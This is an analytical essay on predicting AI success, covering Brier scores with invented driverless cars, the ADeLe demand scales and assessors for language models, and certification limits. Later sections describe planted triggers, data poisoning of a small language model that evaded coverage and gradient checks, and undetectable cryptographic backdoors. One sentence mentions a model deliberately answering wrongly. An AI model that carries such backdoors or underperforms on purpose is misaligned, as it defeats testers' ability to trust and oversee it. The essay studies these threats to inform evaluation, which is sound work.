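F is the family of predictors, for example all simple formulas that use one feature of the road. Each predictor f in F gives a probability of success for each journey, and E is the average over journeys. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a predictor gets its best expected score by giving the true probability, and a worse one by exaggerating its confidence or hedging.

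Suppose 62.5% of a car's journeys are on straight roads, where it always succeeds, and the rest are on winding roads, where it always fails. A predictor that can tell the two kinds of road apart forecasts 1 for straight roads and 0 for winding ones, so it is never wrong and Q is 0.

Now take a car that fails at random on 37.5% of its journeys, with no connection to anything a predictor could know. The best forecast is 0.625 every time, and its expected loss is

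0.625 × (1 − 0.625)² + 0.375 × (0.625 − 0)² = 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234

Anyone who forecasts from the average alone would have the same loss with the first car, so the definition has to name a family of predictors.

A third hypothetical car shows the effect of partial knowledge. Half of its journeys are on winding roads and three-quarters are in fog, independently of each other. It fails only when the road is both winding and foggy, so it also succeeds on 62.5% of journeys.

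| What the predictor knows | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Only the average | 0.234 |
| Whether there is fog | 0.188 |
| Whether the road is winding | 0.094 |
| Both | 0 |

A car with a high loss may still fail in a regular way. The failures of cars E and F might depend on something nobody has recorded, such as the height of the sun. Explaining how the car works could then improve predictions. If an engineer discovers that low sun blinds the cameras, they can add the sun's angle to the predictor, and failures that looked random may fall into a pattern. Zhou and colleagues agree that predictors could use what researchers learn about how a system works, but they don't think passengers need that knowledge. They think people will trust a driverless car because they can predict from the weather and the road whether it will cope.

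Real systems are less clear-cut than the six cars. Zhou and colleagues report figures from a competition in which AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Using the overall success rate to forecast every attempt gave a Brier score of 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 that comes from saying "50%" every time. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding details of the task lowered it to 0.148. Three of those details alone (the reward's size, distance and position) gave almost the same result, 0.154. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which agent was making the attempt. The task details helped much less, although they are the kind of information people need to judge when to rely on a particular agent. Researchers now also train separate models, called assessors, to make such forecasts for language models.

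### Predictable failure

A car that fails on every journey is perfectly predictable. The forecast "0" is always right, so the car's unpredictability, Q, is 0, as it is for a car that always succeeds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. If someone learns only that Q is 0, the likelihood ratio between "it always works" and "it never works" is 1, just as a steady flow did not distinguish a sound pump from one with a constant error. To find out whether and where the car is competent, they have to look at the predictor's forecasts.

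It can also be hard to predict when a simple, explainable system will be right. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that is meant to send each customer complaint to one of five departments but sends them all to the same one, which is correct for 15% of complaints. The program is easy to explain, and anyone can foresee its output. But predicting which complaints it will handle correctly requires working out where each one belongs, which is the job the program was meant to do.

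Their figures for this example are hard to accept. They define predictability here as the best achievable accuracy at forecasting whether the program will be right, and they give 70% for this program and 20% for one that chooses departments at random. Yet always forecasting failure would be right 85% of the time for the program with one answer and 80% of the time for the random one. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of prediction when successes or failures are rare. In this example, always forecasting failure scores well but identifies none of the complaints that the program can handle.

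The Brier score has a similar problem at the other end of the scale. If a car succeeds with overall probability V, forecasting V every time gives a loss of V × (1 − V). For a car that succeeds on 99.9% of journeys, that is about 0.001, even if nobody can tell which journeys will go wrong. Its measured unpredictability is tiny because failures are rare. AUROC, which measures ranking, would be 0.5 for this car if its failures were random, which is closer to what a worried passenger means by unpredictable. Q is a fair way to compare cars with the same success rate, like the six above, but a poor one when success rates differ.

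### The validity envelope and approved conditions

Predictability can make an unreliable system useful if people operate it only where it works. Zhou and colleagues call that region the validity envelope, defined as the largest set of situations in which expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected loss is at most σ. For the third invented car, with ω at 1 and σ at 0, the envelope contains all journeys that are straight, clear or both, which is 62.5% of the total. If the predictor's only information is whether the road is winding, the envelope shrinks to the straight roads, or 50%. Because the owner can't predict fog, she gives up the 12.5% of journeys that are winding but clear, which the car would have completed. The car that fails at random has no such envelope.

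The definition can include journeys that are certain to fail, because both of its conditions apply to averages. Suppose the owner plans 1,000 journeys, of which the car will succeed on 625, and accepts an ω of 0.99. The largest set with a 99% success rate contains those 625 and also 6 journeys on which the car is certain to fail. Those 6 do not add to the loss either, since the predictor correctly forecasts that they will fail, but nobody would want them included. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues discuss a rule that avoids this by setting a threshold for each journey, so that the car goes only if its predicted chance of success on that journey is high enough.

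Driverless cars already have something like a validity envelope. Engineers design a car for stated conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, which they call its operational design domain. Companies and regulators can then restrict the car to those conditions. Kalra and Paddock distinguish cars with "high automation", which drive themselves in certain conditions, from those with "full automation", which can go anywhere a human can. Their figures concern full automation, so they compare the cars with human drivers on all roads.

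The approved conditions may not match the validity envelope, though. People set the approved conditions in advance, based on engineering judgement, tests and law, whereas the envelope depends on where the car actually succeeds and how well someone can predict this. The approved conditions may leave out roads where the car would drive well, because nobody has tested it there yet. They may also include places where it drives badly, such as one awkward junction in a city where it otherwise drives safely. A good record across the approved area doesn't rule out such places, for the same reason that a good overall record is little evidence of how well the car drives in fog.

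In both cases, somebody has to notice in time that conditions are about to change. A car approved for clear weather needs a reliable way to detect approaching fog and a safe way to stop. A human backup driver doesn't fully solve the problem, and Zhou and colleagues argue that she can even make things worse if she can't tell early enough when she will have to take over.

Waymo's service is so reliable in its present conditions that forecasts for individual trips add little. At its reported rates, about one in 300,000 five-mile trips ends in a crash with any reported injury. A passenger who expects to arrive unhurt is almost always right, and checking the weather would hardly improve her forecast. Forecasting becomes much harder when the company moves into a snowy city, where the overall record no longer applies and nobody yet has the data to establish the conditions in which the cars drive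 reliably.

### Should predictability come before performance?

Zhou and colleagues claim that a more predictable system is preferable if everything else is equal. They also make the stronger claim that predictability "should be prioritised over performance", and contrast a predictable car with one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they ask in the caption to the picture of the six cars which is "the most predictable and hence better", whereas in the journal version they ask only which situations are easy to predict.

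The modest claim is sound as long as people can act on the prediction. Give each successful journey a value of 1, each failure a value of −c and each journey not taken a value of 0. A car that succeeds on a perfectly predictable 62.5% of journeys is worth 0.625 per planned journey, because its owner takes only the journeys that will succeed. A car with the same success rate that fails at random is worth 0.625 − 0.375c if she uses it and 0 if she doesn't. The predictable car is therefore worth more whenever c is greater than 0. If she has to travel regardless, she loses most of this advantage, although a warning may still help her prepare.

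The stronger claim fails if taken literally. A car that never completes a journey has an unpredictability of 0, while a car that succeeds on 99.9% of journeys and fails at random on the rest has an unpredictability of about 0.001. Anyone who put predictability first would choose the car that never works. Zhou and colleagues don't want that, and their practical proposals are more balanced. They recommend looking for systems that no rival beats on both validity and predictability, and measuring how accuracy rises as a predictor rejects the least promising cases. Rejecting the least promising 37.5% of journeys raises the predictable car's success rate from 62.5% to 100% but leaves the random car's rate unchanged.

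Whether the predictable 62.5% car is better than the unpredictable 99.9% one depends on how bad a failure is. If a successful journey is worth 1 and a failure does harm c, the predictable car is worth 0.625 per journey and the 99.9% car is worth 0.999 − 0.001c, so the 99.9% car is better if c is below 374. If failing means arriving late, the 99.9% car is clearly better. If failing means a serious injury, most people would put c far above 374 and prefer the predictable car, which stays at home when it can't handle the journey.

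That answer assumes that the owner of the predictable car loses nothing by staying at home. If she instead drives herself on the other 37.5% of journeys, she will sometimes fail too. If she fails on more than one in 375 of those journeys, she and the car together will fail more often than the unpredictable car would have alone.

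## Predicting a language model's success from a task's demands

The owner of a driverless car can use the map and the weather to predict how a journey will go, but someone who types a question into a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer what people write) has no such obvious clues. The model may solve a university mathematics problem and then get a simple sum wrong. Its average test score hardly helps to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly, just as a fleet's crash rate hardly helps to predict whether a car will crash on a particular foggy hill.

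In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues look for the features of a task that make it hard for a language model. They rate how much each question demands of several abilities, and how much of those abilities each model has. They call the set of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". In the paper's supplement, they cite work by Carlini, who found that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting when GPT-4 would be right.

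### The eighteen scales

| Group | What the scales cover |
|---|---|
| General capabilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences, and everyday knowledge |
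| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before) and volume (how long it takes) |

The extraneous scales cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing the thinking it needs. A model may answer a familiar question from memory. It may also fail an exercise of ten easy additions because it has ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing, which is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

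Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three sample questions for each. Level 0 means the question makes no demand of that kind, levels 1 to 4 run from very low to high, and level 5+ covers anything higher. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for the marble may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

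To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to how rare the ability is among people. A question is at level l if a random group of 10^l people would contain someone who can answer it at least 95% of the time, and a group a tenth of that size would not. (The paper actually asks for the highest level that meets the 95% condition. That must be a slip, since a bigger group always meets it more easily.) The rule of three, used earlier for clean driving records, gives the smallest share p of people who could answer a level l question:

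p ≈ 3/10^l

A level 3 question is therefore one that between 3 in 1,000 and 3 in 100 people can answer. Zhou and colleagues use this as a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to later work, so a level 3 question in logic may not be as demanding as one in chemistry.

### A language model as the rater

The questions come from 20 benchmarks, published sets of test questions with known answers. They cover 63 tasks, including law school entrance tests, Olympiad mathematics and predicting the products of chemical reactions. OpenAI's model GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, which makes 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating them all by hand would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

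Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on a sample of 900 items. Three of them rated each item, then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and was never below 0.75, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The authors' agreement with one another before the meeting averaged 0.83.

So GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as their writers do. Outsiders might interpret them differently, and agreement among raters can't show that a level 4 question is harder for a machine than a level 2 one. The choice of rater does not seem to matter much if the rater is competent. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model, matched those of the rubric writers almost as closely as GPT-4o's did and gave similarly good predictions, while a much smaller Llama model did moderately worse on both.

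GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and it was the most predictable of them. Its ratings may reflect what it finds hard itself, but they can't be the whole reason, because it was also the most predictable model for two rival predictors that did not use them. Data cleaning may have contributed. The researchers dropped about 12% of the questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right, which removed borderline cases for GPT-4o in particular.

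Cleaning reduced the set from 21,996 questions to 16,108 by removing those that looked ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked. Users ask many ambiguous and subjective questions, so the predictability figures may be better than anyone would get in ordinary use.

### From right answers to an ability level

Suppose someone wants to know how much natural science Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, can handle. Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science. Otherwise the model might fail a question for lack of, say, logic, and its science would take the blame. This leaves about 3,785 questions. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

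P(success at level l) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a)))

Here k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability, and for Llama-3.1-405B in natural science it is 4.3. An ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model can answer everything up to that level. With an invented k of 1, it would succeed on 91% of questions at level 2, 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. (The real model got fewer than 40% right at level 5.)

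The formal definition of ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which for this curve is

(1/k) × ln(1 + e^(ka))

With k = 1 and a = 4.3, the area is 4.31, so the two definitions give nearly the same ability. They differ more for very weak models, because an ability defined as the area is always above zero. If a were −1, the area would be 0.31.

A model's ability depends less on which questions are in the test than its average score does. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of these science questions correctly. If the researchers had repeated every level 5 question 500 times, the model's average would have dropped below 40%, but its success rate at each level would have stayed the same and its ability would still have been 4.3. The loan model's overall accuracy likewise shifted with the mix of applicants.

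Ability profiles can also explain scores that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to imitate a larger one, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming concepts. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with typical demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. On the hard version of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 or 5, it scores 13.3%. It does slightly worse on GPQA's science questions (59.1%) than on the easy version of OlymMATH (61.8%), although GPQA needs less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialist knowledge GPQA also requires.

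The ratings also show that benchmarks often fail to measure what their designers say they measure. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also tests knowledge of applied and social science. MedCalcBench, meant to test medical calculation, mostly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a long text. A hospital that relies on test scores when buying a model could therefore take a good MedCalcBench score as evidence of medical skill when it is mainly evidence of careful reading.

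### One question from start to finish

One question in the set concerns a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it 5 for knowledge of applied science, which includes medicine, and 4 for natural science. It rated the question 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and 2 or less for everything else. The question makes no demand on everyday knowledge or on modelling other minds.

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, a little above the question's demand of 4, so on that scale alone its chances of answering correctly are slightly better than even. But the question's highest demand is 5, for applied science. If the model's ability there were also 4.3 and its curve had the invented slope used above, its chance of success would be about 33%. This suggests that the model will probably fail because the question needs more specialist knowledge than the model has.

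Zhou and colleagues have a second and more accurate way to make a forecast, which is to train an assessor. An assessor is a separate model that learns from a system's test results to predict whether the system will succeed on a particular question. Theirs is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. It receives the 18 demands and the unguessability figure. Each tree sorts the question by a series of thresholds, such as whether the demand for applied science is above 3, until the question lands in a group of earlier questions with similar demands. If the model answered 27 of the 60 questions in that group correctly, the tree's forecast is 45%. The forest averages the forecasts of all its trees, so if the other trees put the chance somewhat higher, the final forecast might be 52%. (These numbers are invented too.)

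A rater only has to annotate the question to get this forecast, without running Llama-3.1-405B on it. Each tested model has its own assessor, trained only on that model's results. Training an assessor takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

*Training on the test set*, a 2022 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, introduced assessors, which are models trained on another model's test results to predict where it will succeed. Developers normally use those results only to calculate a score. According to the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, an early assessor, itself a small language model, screened out nearly half of a larger model's failures before the larger model ran. The supplement also reports that assessors have been better than language models' own confidence at predicting whether the models will be right. Other researchers try to predict failures from a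 model's activations, which requires access to its internals.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study tested 15 models: six from OpenAI, five Llama models from Meta and four small DeepSeek models. The share of questions they answered correctly ranged from 10.2% for Babbage-002 to 84.3% for OpenAI's o1.

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that work from a question's wording. One averages GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, given further training to predict success from the full text. They scored all three on ranking, by AUROC, and on calibration, by expected calibration error. To calculate the latter, they sorted the forecasts into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compared the average forecast in each band with the share of questions the model got right:

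ECE = Σ (questions in band / all questions) × |success rate − average forecast|

An ECE of 0.01 means the forecasts in a band typically differ from the success rate by about one percentage point. The figures below, from a preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| | Demand-based | Fine-tuned Llama | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
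| Familiar tasks: AUROC | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Familiar tasks: ECE | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Held-out tasks: AUROC | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Held-out tasks: ECE | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.047 |

For held-out tasks, the assessor was trained on no questions from the task it was predicting. When the researchers held out whole benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell to 0.75 and its ECE rose to 0.04, while the other two assessors' performance fell far more. A predictor that always forecast the model's average accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.5 in every test.

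On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than a language model given the text. Even on held-out tasks, their lead in AUROC is only about 0.02. Their advantage in calibration is bigger, with a typical error of 2 percentage points against the language model's 7.5. Once someone has rated the questions, using the ratings also takes much less computation, since training the Llama assessor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

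The most capable models were among the hardest to predict on unfamiliar material. In the preprint, holding out whole benchmarks lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions in the set, which leaves an assessor few failures by the strong models to learn from.

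In the supplement's calibration charts, the assessor gave GPT-4o a better than 90% chance of success on 5,615 questions, or 35% of the total. Because the forecasts are so well calibrated, GPT-4o must have answered about 95% of those correctly, compared with 71% of all questions. The odds of a right answer were therefore more than 7 times higher on those questions than overall. A user who insisted on a 90% chance could give GPT-4o about a third of the work and o1 a little over half. The questions that meet this threshold form each model's validity envelope, like the driverless car's. But the assessor gave o1 less than a 10% chance on only 2 of the 16,108 questions, so a user could almost never learn from it that o1 was nearly certain to fail.

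*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the research, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which comes from familiar tasks. On held-out tasks, its AUROC was 0.852. AUROC measures only ranking, not the share of individual forecasts that are correct.

### Hard tasks and hard questions

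AUROC has a weakness when researchers pool many tasks, as they did here. Suppose GPT-4o correctly answers a question from the SAT, an American university entrance test, but gets one wrong from ChemLLMBench, a harder chemistry benchmark. A predictor will rank this pair correctly if it gives every chemistry question a lower chance of success than every SAT question, even if it can't distinguish the chemistry questions GPT-4o can answer from those it can't.

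Published figures can be used to calculate how well a predictor would do if it knew only GPT-4o's average accuracy on each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues report these averages, which range from 27.2% on ChemLLMBench to 98.9% on Date Arithmetic. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists the number of questions in each task. A predictor that forecast the benchmark's average for every question would do no better than chance within any one benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.5, but would have an AUROC of about 0.81 over the pooled questions.

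A forecast based on the benchmark alone can score at most 0.81, not far below the demand-based assessor's 0.88. Only about a tenth of all pairs of a success and a failure come from the same benchmark, so a predictor can do well on the pooled score with almost no skill at telling apart the questions within a benchmark. The assessor's higher score means it has learned something beyond which benchmark a question comes from. But some of the difference may come from knowing which of the 63 tasks are hard, and how much can't be determined from the pooled score.

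The results on held-out tasks are more impressive in this respect, because the assessor must predict an unfamiliar task's difficulty from its demands alone, but they still mix the two kinds of knowledge. How much this matters depends on the user. A company deciding which departments should use a model mainly needs to know which tasks it does well. A clinic that uses a model only to calculate doses needs to know which doses it will get wrong, and it can learn very little about that from a pooled AUROC of 0.81 or even 0.88. Calculating AUROC within each task and then averaging would be a better guide.

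PredictaBoard, a benchmark that Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2025, addresses a different weakness in comparisons of predictors by scoring a language model and its predictor together. The comparison then covers how good the model is as well as how predictable it is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their own assessor could be compared with others this way. Joint scoring would not by itself solve the pooling problem, because a predictor that rejected every chemistry question would still improve the pair's record on a mixed test.

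### Forecasts with a reason attached

All of this evidence is black-box. The researchers did not examine any model's weights or activations, and they had no access to the internals of OpenAI's models. Even so, the method infers a feature of the model, its ability on each scale, from thousands of right and wrong answers, and uses that feature to explain other answers as well as predict them.

The fine-tuned Llama assessor ranks familiar questions just as well, but it returns only a probability. A user who sees a forecast of 20% can't tell whether to supply missing facts, break the question into parts or try another model. With the demand ratings, she can see that the question requires a lot of applied science but little logic, so a model with more knowledge would be a better choice. She can also check the ratings against the rubric and disagree with them.

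A model's low science ability can explain why it fails hard science questions, even though the ability is inferred from such failures. The explanation would be circular if the ability only redescribed the failures it came from. But the researchers can estimate the ability from one set of questions and use it to predict the model's results on another. The prediction rules out some results in advance, so it could turn out to be wrong.

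A more serious difficulty is that the accurate forecasts come from the random forest, which never uses the ability profile. The high AUROC is therefore good evidence that the demand ratings help predict success, but only indirect evidence that the model has a particular level of ability, such as 4.3, in any area. Microsoft's summary obscures this by presenting the 88% figure as the result of comparing a model's profile with a task's demands.

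Some of the predictive power also has little to do with ability. The supplement ranks the 19 features by how much the forecasts worsen when the researchers shuffle that feature's values. Unguessability (how hard a question is to guess) comes second, behind the demand for knowing what one knows. An assessor that uses only unguessability, atypicality (how unfamiliar the question is) and volume (how long it takes) still predicts fairly well.

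Zhou and colleagues describe the result as "causal explanation and prediction". They argue, for example, that if the small DeepSeek model's quantitative ability dropped from 4.5 to 3, its score on school mathematics would barely change, but that a drop to 1 would lower the score sharply. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the profile. To test it, someone would have to weaken that ability in the model without weakening the others and rerun the questions. A profile also does not show how the model arrives at an answer. Two models with identical profiles might solve the same problem in different ways, and one of those ways might fail on inputs that the test did not include.

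### Success that does not fall steadily

An ability level is a good summary only if success falls steadily as demand rises. Zhou and colleagues report this pattern, but their fitted curves can't confirm it because the fitting method makes every curve fall. The researchers add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half the total weight. Only the success rates at the five real levels can show whether the decline is steady.

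The curve relating success to demand level is steeper on some scales than on others. For attention and scanning, most models succeed at levels 1 and 2 and fail at 5, so the ability level is informative. For social science the curves are much flatter, and a question's level is less useful for predicting whether the model will answer it correctly. If a model handles level 4 questions but has an odd weakness at level 2, its ability level won't show the weakness. The random forest predicts such cases better because it can learn that success dips and then recovers, provided that the test contains enough examples of the dip.

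The top of the scale is also a problem, because the set contains few questions at level 5 or above and the best models still answer a fair share of them. Some ability scores therefore come out well above 5, where there are no questions to check them. This matters more as models improve. The version of o1 in the study dates from December 2024, and Microsoft's summary names GPT-5 among the models with better reasoning but gives no figures for it. Profiling a current model in the same detail will require harder questions, and Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so that others could add levels without changing the old results.

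Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to forecast. The ADeLe questions are all text with a definite answer, and very few resemble an agent's work. An agent can be likely to fail a task even when every step is easy. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. The volume scale partly accounts for this because it measures how long a task takes. But an agent's early choices also change what its later steps demand, so a rater who sees only the initial request may not know what to rate. Automatic grading is also less reliable for such tasks, and an assessor needs graded results to learn from.

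Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper about measuring propensities, trains assessors on the demand levels to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. The ADeLe scales measure only what a question requires and how far a model can meet it, so a model that could answer a level 2 question but chose to answer it wrongly would receive a lower ability score.

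## Two models that sampled tests cannot tell apart

An assessor learns only from a model's right and wrong answers. If two language models gave identical answers to all 16,108 ADeLe questions, they would get the same ability profile and forecasts, even if one of them behaved very differently on questions outside the set. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves more generally that two models can agree exactly on every statistic a tester calculates from a sample of test cases, even though one is sound and the other fails badly when conditions change.

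They call this a separation theorem and conclude that good predictions can't certify a model against such failures, and that somebody has to examine how the model decides. The theorem is correct, but how much follows from it depends on who picks the test cases.

### An input that is always zero in testing

Suppose a bank has two models for scoring loan applicants (the example is invented). Model A calculates

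score = 2 × income − 1.5 × debt

where both inputs are relative to the average applicant. It turns the score into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Model B does the same with one extra term:

score = 2 × income − 1.5 × debt + 8 × broker

The broker input is 1 if the application came through a broker and 0 if it didn't. The bank doesn't accept applications from brokers yet, so the input is 0 for everyone in the test data. Multiplying it by eight still gives zero, so the two models give every test applicant the same score.

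Any figure the bank calculates from the test applicants, their repayment records and the models' outputs must therefore be the same for both models. This includes accuracy, calibration and coverage. Coverage is used in conformal prediction, where a model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one a stated share of the time, such as 90%. It measures how often the set actually contains the right answer.

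Then the bank starts accepting applications through brokers. Model A gives a heavily indebted applicant a score of −3, which means a 5% chance of repaying. If she applies through a broker, model B gives her a score of 5, which means a 99% chance.

That is the whole proof, apart from choosing the extra weight and the share of later cases with the input switched on. Shakhovska and colleagues checked it on simulated data with a 12-input classifier, using a planted weight of 8:

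| | Sound model | Model with planted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in testing | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Coverage in testing | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Calibration error in testing | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy once the input is active | 0.824 | 0.409 |

Every result from the sampled test is exactly as probable with one model as with the other, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Testing another million applicants of the same kind would leave it at 1. (The test still counts against other bad models, such as one that ignores debt.)

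The theorem shows that such a pair exists. Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that models in use typically contain a dormant input, but they give some realistic examples. An attacker may have planted a trigger, or a sensor may be active only in an emergency.

### An input that is almost always zero

Few inputs are exactly zero throughout testing, so the preprint also covers nearly dormant inputs. It measures how close an input is to dormant by ε, the input's standard deviation in the test data. An on-off input with an ε of 0.1 is on in about 1% of cases. In the simulation, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, and the difference in their accuracy grew roughly in proportion to ε.

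The difference in some of these statistics need not vanish as ε goes to zero, although Shakhovska and colleagues state that it vanishes in every one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 test applicants comes through a broker. Even if model B misjudged all of them, its overall accuracy would differ from model A's by at most 0.1 percentage points. But accuracy among broker applicants is also a statistic of the test data, and the two models can differ greatly on it however rare those applicants are.

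In practice, it is hard to collect enough applicants from brokers. By the rule of three, the bank needs about 3,000 random applicants to have a 95% chance of including even one from a broker, and it would want dozens. It also has to think to examine these applicants separately. The same problem arises in judging a driverless fleet's record in fog.

### When the tester chooses the inputs

The bank can tell the models apart with one altered application, without waiting for brokers. It can take any test applicant, change the broker input from 0 to 1 and run both models again. Model A's score stays the same and model B's rises by 8. A tester who can see the scores of a 12-input linear model can work out all its weights in 13 runs.

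Shakhovska and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem covers only statistics of sampled test cases. But they also advise that when nobody can inspect a model's internals, as with a model offered through a vendor's interface, it cannot be certified against this kind of failure before release under the theorem's constraints. Those constraints don't describe a vendor's interface, which normally lets customers enter whatever they like. The preprint classes a model's sensitivity to each input as structural information, which a tester must read from the model itself. Yet the bank has just measured that sensitivity from outside, by changing an input and watching the score. The theorem separates sampled evidence from chosen evidence, and a tester can collect either kind without seeing the model's internals.

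White-box evidence can also miss a dormant fault, as one of the preprint's experiments shows. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict which messages on the Telegram app would be widely forwarded. They planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages from one class. When 20% of those messages contained the phrase, adding it to a message from the other class made the model misclassify that message 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained without the planted phrase. Coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, so it did not reveal the fault. The researchers then used the model's gradients to calculate how much each word contributed to its output. This check also missed the fault because they ran it only on clean messages, where the phrase never appeared. They ran each level of poisoning once, so the percentages are rough.

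### What the explanation check compares

The remedy in the preprint is to certify a model's explanations as well as its predictions. The check lists how strongly the model's score responds to each input and compares this profile with a reference profile. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which Shakhovska and colleagues call fidelity:

fidelity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

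Model A's profile is (2, 1.5, 0) and model B's is (2, 1.5, 8), ignoring signs. With A as the reference, B's fidelity is 6.25 / (2.5 × 8.38), or about 0.30. In the simulated test, fidelity fell from 1.00 to 0.19.

"Fidelity" is a confusing name for this measure. A list of model B's three weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation of its scores, but B gets a low value because it differs from model A. A is the reference, so it automatically gets the maximum value.

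Suppose instead that the third input is a fraud alert that never went off during testing, and that one model gives it a weight of −8 and the other a weight of zero. The model with the large weight is now the sound one, because the other would approve loans to fraudsters. Neither the test data nor the comparison of profiles can show which model is better. The bank has to know already that fraud alerts should affect the decision and that brokers shouldn't. Jacovi and colleagues make such prior knowledge a condition of intrinsic trust.

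When nobody has that knowledge, a model trained on plentiful clean data can serve as the reference. The check is still useful, but it then detects that a model has changed rather than that it is wrong. Shakhovska and colleagues tried this with a linear classifier on the Telegram task, planting a cue in up to 80% of the widely forwarded training messages. The share of other messages that the cue could disguise rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed at about 90%, and accuracy on validation data containing the same planted cue rose from 73% to 89%. The distance from the reference profile (1 minus fidelity) rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and the researchers present it as the only measurement that tracked the attack.

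But the preprint's limit for an acceptable distance is 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned classifier, which an attacker controls, would have passed. Clean classifiers trained on 1,200 messages or fewer had distances of 0.24 to 0.33 and would have failed because they had too little data.

### Faults that nobody can feasibly find

The broker input was easy to find because it is a single switch. Suppose instead that a model misbehaves only when 40 on-off inputs form one particular pattern. There are about 1.1 trillion patterns, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need 35 years to try them all. A linear model can't have a fault like this, because each input affects the score separately, but a neural network can.

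Cryptography makes the search even harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering an input. The company could then sell loan applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that, for example, adjusts the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

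Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can do this to any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original. Seeing some doctored applications doesn't help them make new ones either. Choosing inputs therefore detects this fault no better than sampling them, and the likelihood ratio is again practically 1.

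Someone who read the model's code might still notice the mechanism. But for certain classes of model, the paper shows that an inspector with the complete model and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether it contains a backdoor. One class uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the inputs through randomly chosen wave functions and learns how to weight the results. Another is a simple network with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. They don't cover large language models, and the paper leaves open how far the result extends to other popular training methods.

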